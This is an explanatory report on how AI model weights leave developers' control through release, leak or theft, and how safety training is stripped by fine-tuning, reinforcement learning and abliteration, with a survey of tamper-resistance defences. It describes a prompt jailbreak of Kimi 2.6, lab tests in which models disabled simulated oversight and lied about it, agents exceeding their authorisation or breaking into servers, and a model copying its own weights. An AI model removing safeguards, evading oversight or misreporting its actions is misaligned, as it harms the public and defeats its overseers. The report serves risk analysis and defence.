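# Weight theft and malicious fine-tuning: how AI models can become autonomous systems their developers never intended

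## What a developer controls, and what is lost when the weights leave

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run and change the model. Weight theft means taking this file from the company that made it. Malicious fine-tuning means training a copy a little further to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so people can alter these open-weight models without stealing them.

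Nothing in how AI models are built prevents someone else's changes to a company's model from producing a machine that seeks power. Seeking power here means gaining resources, access or influence, or resisting shutdown, beyond what the people affected have authorised. Such a machine could come about even if, as a common reassurance holds, no company wants to build one. How likely this is depends partly on how much of the developer's control goes with the model's file, and most of it does not.

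### Weights, training and agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each weight is the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm checks the network's output, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. WXXI News, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), likened weights to the knobs and dials of a machine, though there are billions of them and nobody sets them by hand.

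The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, people write example answers and rate the model's own attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer wants.

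Both stages of training change the same file of numbers, so anyone who can edit what a model knows can also edit what it refuses to do. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, is a common way to do this. A hospital might use it to improve medical note-taking, or speakers of a minority language might use it to adapt a model to their own speech. It can also undo safety training. This cost a few hundred dollars in studies reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). A related editing tool took less than ten minutes in a newspaper test reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who obtains the file avoids that expense and pays only for the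 alteration.

By itself, a model turns an input into an output and stops. It becomes an agent when other software, known as scaffolding, connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model names an action, and the scaffolding carries it out, for example by running a program or opening a web page, then returns the result to the model as its next input. No person has to approve each round. Scaffolding is not part of the weights, and much of it is public, so a capable model is harder to get than the scaffolding to run it. Anthropic found in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that freely downloadable frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding that a suspected state-sponsored group used for autonomous cyberattacks in 2025.

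### What a host can do

As long as a model runs only on computers that its developer controls or authorises, users can send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. Toh and Jain write that this allows a host to monitor and rate-limit use, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Companies used most of these powers in 2026.

The widest use of these controls came in June. On the 12th, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first, for a select group of government-approved organisations, according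 to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety filter tuned to block a single technique that Amazon researchers had flagged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The shutdown was blunt and cut off many people who had done nothing wrong. But Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide, patch it and restore it within three weeks because every running copy was on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

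A developer that hosts its own model can also monitor how people use it. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's investigators found and disrupted operations ranging from espionage to fraud through fake dating apps. They used what they learned to strengthen safeguards and passed intelligence to the authorities where they thought it appropriate. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic had banned accounts for misuse that could support biological weapons development, and that it could see this activity partly because the model ran on a closed system. But monitoring did not prevent the misuse. In one case Anthropic described, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to go after further victims.

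A developer can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's safety standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Such a decision keeps the model out of use only while the company alone has the weights. A thief who took them would have a system that its own developer had judged unfit for users.

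### What remains once someone else has a copy

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. A developer's other controls are no more effective once the weights are released.

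| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once another party holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The host screens all traffic | The holder runs the model without them |
| Monitoring | The host can log and review use | No traffic reaches the developer |
| Customer checks and bans | The host can refuse or close an account | There is no account to close |
| Patches | One update reaches every user | The holder can ignore it |
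| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Users can try to get round them with clever prompts | The holder can also train or edit them away |

Trained refusals are the only one of these protections contained in the model file itself. A downloaded model's safety therefore depends almost entirely on how hard those refusals are to remove and on what the model never learned. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this onerous. Bengio and colleagues see more promise in limiting what the model learns. They cite evidence that removing harmful material before pre-training can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. They also note that OpenAI,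 which used some of these protective techniques on its gpt-oss models, fine-tuned them adversarially and reported that the altered versions stayed below its high-capability thresholds. This result is encouraging for those models but less reassuring about stronger ones, and Bengio and colleagues add that researchers still struggle to measure how well such safeguards withstand real attackers.

Safety testing also becomes much less useful, because the developer tests only one particular file. Toh and Jain point out that anyone can then retrain that file, merge it with another model or wrap it in an agent, with no obligation to test the result before using it.

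Some indirect ways of tracking the weights remain. Websites that distribute models can take down dangerous versions, which stops casual users but not people who have already saved a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists other methods: watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that link an altered copy to its source, checks on publicly hosted variants, and inference from the abuse that hosts see on comparable closed models. It also says that these techniques do not close the gap in visibility. A developer may learn from them that misuse is happening somewhere, but cannot use them to stop the copy.

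Theft is in one respect worse than publication, because the developer may not have prepared the model for release. A company that intends to publish the weights can first filter the training data and test how the model behaves after tampering. If it intends only to host the model, it may rely instead on filters, monitoring and bans, which don't constrain someone running stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would carry risks like those of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations, and that closed models are on average more capable.

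Losing control of a copy does not always lead to harm. CBS News reported that after OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, its staff used open-weight models to help investigate. The safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged their work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators needed the same freedom from a developer's safeguards that lets a criminal discard a filter.

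### The route in four steps

For a company's model to become an autonomous system that the company never intended, four things have to happen.

1. The weights leave, because the developer publishes them, an insider leaks them or an intruder steals them. This fails if the developer keeps the model hosted and its security holds.
2. Someone removes the safeguards. This fails if the removal ruins the model's usefulness, or achieves little because the model lacks the dangerous knowledge anyway.
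3. Someone supplies goals, through instructions or through further training. This fails if the system loses track of its goal during long tasks, or learns a different one from the one its trainer had in mind.
4. The system runs and sustains itself. It needs computing power, money and access, and it has to keep them while other people try to take them away. This fails if any of these runs out or if defenders shut the system down.

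Different people can carry out different steps. The developer of an open-weight model performs the first step itself, and Casper and colleagues observe that such models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, across several jurisdictions.

The route is only as strong as its weakest step. Let p₁ be the chance that the weights leave, p₂ the chance that someone then removes the safeguards, and so on, with each chance conditional on the steps before it. The chance that one attempt gets all the way is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, which can never exceed the smallest of the four. If the first three steps were each 90% likely and the last only 5%, the whole would come to under 4%. (These figures are only an illustration.)

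That is the chance for a single attempt, however, and someone who keeps the stolen weights can try again. Twenty independent attempts at just under 4% each would give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. But whether the attempts are independent depends on why the last step fails. If it fails because of bad luck or a careless operator, repetition helps. If it fails because no available model can keep itself running against opposition, all twenty attempts will fail, and so will any others until models improve.

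### Three outcomes that people confuse

Much of the harm a modified model could do doesn't require full autonomy, since an operator can pay the bills and keep it running. Whether the model counts as power-seeking depends on who chose its goal and who can still stop it.

A stolen model will often be a tool that obeys a malicious operator. Anthropic's investigators described a spying operation, consistent with Russian state activity, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. The agents were highly autonomous, but in Anthropic's account they did what the operator wanted, and any power they gained went to the operator. The group used hosted Claude models, so this kind of harm does not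 require the weights to leave the developer, though having the weights would have removed the risk of a ban.

An agent can also pursue its operator's goal beyond the operator's control, either by using means the operator didn't choose or by continuing when the operator can't stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Milder overstepping happens in ordinary development. OpenAI's head of safety systems, in a statement that appeared in Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns*, named "staying within scope and authorisation" among the shortcomings of GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that exceeds its permissions is still far from one that nobody can shut down, and Bengio and colleagues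 reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Most operators, including criminals, have strong reasons to avoid that, but a few might seek it. Bengio and colleagues list malice, the belief that less human control would be good, and ethical objections to restricting AI systems as possible motives, and they consider the number of such people very uncertain.

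Training can also give an agent goals that nobody chose. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, fetching the coin and going to that spot had looked identical and earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go to the spot. This can happen to a thief as well as a developer, so someone who fine-tunes a stolen model towards one goal may end up with a system that pursues another.

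Some real cases are hard to classify. In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard used prompts alone to get past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to CBS News, the model then produced a new name for itself, which the researcher had not suggested, and later set up a second assistant with fewer restrictions. The researchers had also prompted it to "abandon all caution" and to think of a use for its unrestricted capabilities, so its output is better evidence that it was following the prompts than that it had a goal nobody chose.

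## How weights leave a developer's control: release, leak and theft

Developers themselves publish most of the weights that leave their control. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese-language benchmark for AI agents, covers open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and the Japanese project LLM-jp. Leaks and thefts matter mainly because developers do not publish their strongest models.

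### Open release

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot put the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3 online. This made K3 the largest known open-weight model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had reached 1.6 trillion. Moonshot built K3 to work as an agent, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". The company also published tools for running agents at scale, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Anyone could therefore legally get, from one company, both a model that scored close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks and the tools to run it as an agent.

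The file is 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on an external hard drive. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter by the day of the release. The chipmaker NVIDIA also hosts it. Such files can spread widely. The download counter for *Kimi K2.5*, an earlier and smaller Moonshot AI model, stood at 5.35 million.

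To undo the release, Moonshot would have to find and delete every copy, including those on offline drives and in countries where it may have no legal standing. If it missed one, anyone holding that copy could duplicate it at almost no cost, and the duplicates would work exactly as well as the original. The American research organisation RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

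Moonshot kept some legal control over K3. Under the licence, a business that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This requirement can deter a firm with a known address and revenue to protect, but it has little effect on someone who runs the model anonymously. A firm that breaks the terms also still has a working copy of the model.

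Published weights can also be a starting point for stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher in *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, apparently because of further training.

### Leaks

A leak has the same result as a release, except that the developer did not choose it. In 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked and could not be recalled.

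In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. In early March someone posted the weights on a public forum, where anyone could download them. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online and came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on some tests. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Both models are weak by 2026 standards, so the leaks are now useful mostly as evidence of how weights leak.

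Meta and Mistral had each already given a model's weights to outsiders, so the security of their own computers was largely irrelevant. Employees with access to the weights pose the same problem. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. To get around this dispute, RAND suggests letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult but still allows researchers to run experiments.

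### How RAND measures protection against theft

Discussions of weight theft usually cite a study by RAND. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to gain access to a model's weights.

RAND's 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over someone's credentials, defeating the access controls, and bypassing the main defences, for instance by finding a less well guarded copy of the weights. The other five are physical intrusion, including armed break-ins and military takeover; eavesdropping and other access to isolated networks; attacks specific to AI systems; compromised suppliers; and bribing, extorting or planting staff. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets.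 Strong defences against one category don't make up for weak defences against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

The experts then rated how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to carry out each attack in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. They judged that eight of the attacks were probably beyond the ability of crime syndicates and less capable attackers, but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may overlook those eight.

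RAND defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | Examples of what the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Require multifactor login; encrypt weights where practical |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights only on servers; commission outside security reviews |
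| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restrict staff to software that resists copying; build two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave; build four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Store weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; build eight independent layers |

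In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale is a good summary of informed opinion, but nobody has measured how often a level 4 system would withstand attack.

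The size of the file is one advantage for the defender. A model as large as Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, but nearly five months at one megabit per second. This is why defenders may limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with little effect on legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and harmful to that work. Research has since shown that a thief could compress the weights considerably before sending them out, which reduces the defender's advantage.

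According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

### Where the leading developers stand

Anthropic comes closest to stating its level in public. It designed its current protections to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of its latest risk report by the security blog rud.is. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through chains of software flaws nobody else has discovered. Anthropic added that no developer of leading models, itself included, currently meets that higher standard. Its protections are near level 3 on RAND's scale, or slightly below it because level 3 also covers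 insiders.

In December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify this. Neither company gave its own level in its reply in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said that model security was a main priority and that it protected its models in several layers, partly with AI tools. The anonymous sources would be weak evidence on their own, but the reported rating fits what Anthropic had admitted in August.

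Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder. New data centres belong to several providers whose security varies, so an attacker has more places to try. AI models are also improving faster than defences, which helps less skilled attackers. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people before anyone can access the weights. But the company blacked out its caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

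### The record so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This suggests that no hacker has stolen them to publish, since the file would then be public. It is weak evidence against theft by a spy agency, which would keep quiet, and the victim might not know. Many national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intruders of this kind usually go undetected for years.

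People sometimes also describe two other kinds of incident, both in the news in 2026, as stealing a model. In April a small group of outsiders gained the use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, traces the breach to a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. The worker guessed the model's online location using naming patterns exposed in an earlier hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, then let colleagues in. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic gave different details, saying that contractors at data-labelling firms got an access key by exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform and could reach the model for roughly two weeks.

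The outsiders could send requests to Mythos but never had the weights, so they could not retrain the model or keep a copy. According to Tom's Hardware, they used it for simple jobs such as building websites. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the breach, but their use had gone unnoticed for two weeks, which is a poor result for such a closely restricted model. RAND also lists suppliers with weak security as one way to get at weights.

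The second kind of incident is distillation, in which someone sends a model a large number of requests, saves its answers, and trains another model to respond in the same way. RAND includes this among its 38 attack vectors because its researchers were concerned about imitations of a model as well as copies of its weights. But the new model has different weights, and it may perform as well as the original on the subjects the requests covered and worse on others.

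In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic had made its own accusations, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, among the companies Anthropic named. The Decoder suggested that K3's weaker results in hacking and mathematics might be a sign of distillation. That is a guess, since a model trained without copying could have the same gaps. If the accusations are correct, some of the hosted models' abilities have already passed into files that anyone can download, without any theft of weights.

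Anthropic tries to make its models harder to distil by passing much of the text they write between actions through a smaller model, which returns a shorter paraphrase that gives an imitator less to learn from. It tested this and a related defence by training other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. It also expects stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, because they make a model's abilities harder to get by other means.

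### Who would steal weights, and what they would do with them

The thief's motive affects what happens to the model afterwards. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay by Banerjee, gives the most useful list of motives. Banerjee describes the essay as hastily written, and it offers reasoning rather than evidence, but little evidence is available because there are no confirmed thefts to study.

Some obvious motives for theft are weak. A thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more computing power and lower costs. The developer could also recognise its model, for example by training it in advance to respond to a secret phrase. Selling the weights to a government might bring in more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that the market is large when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

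Stealing weights is also not the best way to learn how to build such models. Weights show a model's architecture and, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), some of the innovations behind it. But most of a company's know-how is in its code, documents and researchers' heads. It is harder to guard than a single file and may be easier to steal.

Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is one that its developer has not released and is using to speed up its own research. If such a model made researchers five times as productive, a country that was behind could run a stolen copy in its own laboratories and catch up much faster. States are the most likely to steal such a model, because they have both the skill to get past level 3 and the computing power to use it.

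A state also has good reasons to keep a stolen model secret and under control. Exposure would harm its diplomatic relations and prompt the victim to tighten security, which might prevent further thefts. An agent that spread across the internet on its own would risk revealing the theft. The state would probably remove the model's safeguards and might well build agents for spying or cyberattacks, but it would want to control them closely. Accidents and a second theft are the more plausible dangers. RAND points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, and the CIA's hacking tools were among the material exposed. A similar breach could expose a stolen model in a government data centre.

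Criminals have less to lose from exposure and fewer means of keeping a system contained, but they also have less reason to steal a model. For most purposes, they can download an open model like Kimi K3 for free, and Level 3 security is meant to stop them from stealing weights. A stolen model would appeal to them mainly if it could do something no open model could, and even then most would want a tool that earned them money.

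Ideologues are the hardest to predict. A group that believed AI should belong to everyone might steal a model to publish it. Banerjee considers this very unlikely unless attacking becomes much easier than defending. If it happened, it would combine the worst features of theft and release, because the model would be among the strongest in existence, its developer would not have prepared it for publication, and nobody could recall it. Even if the thieves did not want an autonomous system, anyone who downloaded the model could try to make one.

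Banerjee's list also includes the model itself, which might copy its weights to computers that its developer doesn't monitor. In that case, the model would have been pursuing its own goals before it copied them.

Apart from that case, the thieves most capable of stealing a leading model have the strongest reasons to keep it under their control. The people most likely to let a model operate without human control would find it very hard to steal a leading one, so they are much more likely to start from an open-weight model, which is somewhat weaker but requires no theft.

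## Removing safety training, and attempts to make it permanent

Someone who wants an open-weight model to follow orders that its developer trained it to refuse must first remove the refusals. Removing them is usually inexpensive, because safety training changes how a model answers certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals permanent, and outside testers have defeated most of those they tried. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, though only for some kinds of knowledge.

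### Why refusals come off easily

Before safety training starts, a model has already learned about virology, computer security and much else in pre-training. Safety training teaches it to recognise and decline certain requests, which it can do without losing any of that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 called this kind of change a "wrapper", meaning a minimal alteration on top of abilities that are still there. Further training on a related task quickly brings the hidden abilities back.

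Fine-tuning can remove refusals much as safety training added them. The trainer shows the model harmful requests paired with full answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse even techniques meant to make open models resist having their refusals removed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the organisation Concordia AI, warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also erode refusals by accident. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes may therefore end up with one that is easier to misuse.

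Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to copy. To remove refusals, an attacker gives higher scores to attempts that comply with harmful requests. This takes more skill and computing power than training the model to copy examples, but the model is more likely to keep its reasoning ability because it learns from answers in its own style.

Abliteration needs no training at all. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In many models, requests that the model will refuse lie in a consistent direction from requests that it will answer. Someone who finds that direction can edit the weights so that the layers no longer register it, and much of the refusing stops. (In the largest models refusal involves several directions spread over many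 layers, so the edit is harder to get right.)

The edit can leave a model's other abilities almost untouched. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied it to a small Llama model from Meta, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 68% to 67%. They also found that an edited model's internal representations of the harmful requests it now answered had moved towards those of harmless requests. They suggested that refusal depends on a model's ability to tell the two apart. That can't be the full explanation, because the model still refused some requests whose representations had moved in the same way.

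Customers can also remove a hosted model's safety training if its developer lets them fine-tune it. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested three such models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with a smaller open-weight version of DeepSeek's R1. Before fine-tuning, all four refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a scale of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. Murphy and colleagues call the result an "evil twin", a model with the original's abilities but none of its safeguards. They say a simple filter on the hosted models' answers would have stopped their attack.

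The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, but one capable team can publish a copy without them for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Removing a model's refusals usually produces a tool that obeys more orders than before. It does not in itself give the model a goal, although some narrow kinds of fine-tuning have had wider effects on behaviour.

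### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In the most thorough public test of malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger of the company's gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could before the models' release in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

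They first added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This required only mild adjustment of the training.

They then tried to make the model better at two dangerous subjects, biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles in which players break into a program or system to find hidden text. They compared its results with o3's, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

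| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
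| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Much of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing requests and from its use of the browser. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

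The hacking results were more surprising, because the extra training barely helped. The original model had never refused a task in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It rarely used the browser, and gained anything useful from it only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, misused tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone privately searching a program's published code for flaws could make that many tries, but someone attacking a live system that many times would probably attract attention.

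The study made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it was, because the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. They may also have underestimated what a patient attacker could get from gpt-oss, because the training sets were small, the agent software was basic, and nobody put back the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

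The largest omission is autonomy. OpenAI tracks severe risks in biology, hacking and self-improvement, which is an AI's ability to speed up AI research. The researchers left out self-improvement because they judged that the model was not close to the "High" level and that a little more training was unlikely to get it there. This was a reasonable guess about a model from 2025, and the hacking results give it some support, but nobody measured it. The researchers also did not test whether an altered gpt-oss would try to acquire resources, copy itself or resist shutdown. Their results are good evidence of what one model could do for a malicious operator in biology and hacking, but they reveal little about how it would act if left to run alone.

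Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because a series of small additions could take open models to a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large step. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it maliciously before release.

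### Removing a refusal costs less than adding an ability

In the gpt-oss study, removing refusals was an easy first step, but adding abilities required specialist data, one of the best training systems in the world and a budget that could run to millions of dollars. Even then, the gains in hacking were too small to distinguish from chance. Removing refusals alone has cost as little as a few hundred dollars or taken as little as a few minutes. Casper and colleagues point out that even a defence that withstands thousands of steps of further training (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) might delay an attacker by only minutes and add only tens of dollars in costs. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down much more.

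An attacker who removes a model's refusals therefore gets mostly the abilities the developer built. Removing refusals doesn't make a mediocre hacker any better, but for nearly the same price the attacker can remove them from a model that is already an excellent one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows as models get larger.

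Fine-tuning or even running the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. According to the framework, the direct risk is therefore likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But anyone who downloads a model that such a group has altered needs only the resources to run it.

### Training a model to resist change

The obvious defence is to train the refusals in more deeply. An influential early attempt, *Tampering Attack Resistance* or TAR, came from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, checks how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

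average over simulated attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λ × U(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, H measures how readily the attacked model gives harmful answers, and U measures how much usefulness the original model has lost. λ is how much the developer values usefulness relative to resistance.

The weakness of this approach is that the model learns to resist the kinds of attack its developer simulated, and a real attacker can use a different kind. TAR's inventors tested it against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning in each subject and considered the results encouraging. They also found that its resistance varied when the attacker saved computing power by training only a small number of weights, or trained at a speed that the simulated attacks hadn't included.

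A later method called SEAM is designed so that fine-tuning a model for harm makes it worse at everything else. It sets the weights so that the changes that improve harmful answers are as close as possible to the opposite of those that improve ordinary answers. A thief would be left with a compliant but useless model, which is one way an attempt to turn stolen weights into an autonomous system can fail.

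These defences have done poorly when people other than their inventors tested them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test, because earlier researchers had used different attacks and measures of success. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which were versions of one Llama model with extra defences. Two of the attacks imitated ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six deliberately retrained the model to comply, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched for the version of the attack that did the most damage without lowering the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth.

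Every model failed against at least one attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully compliant, specific and convincing harmful answer, all 21 scored at least 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone did not protect the larger models.

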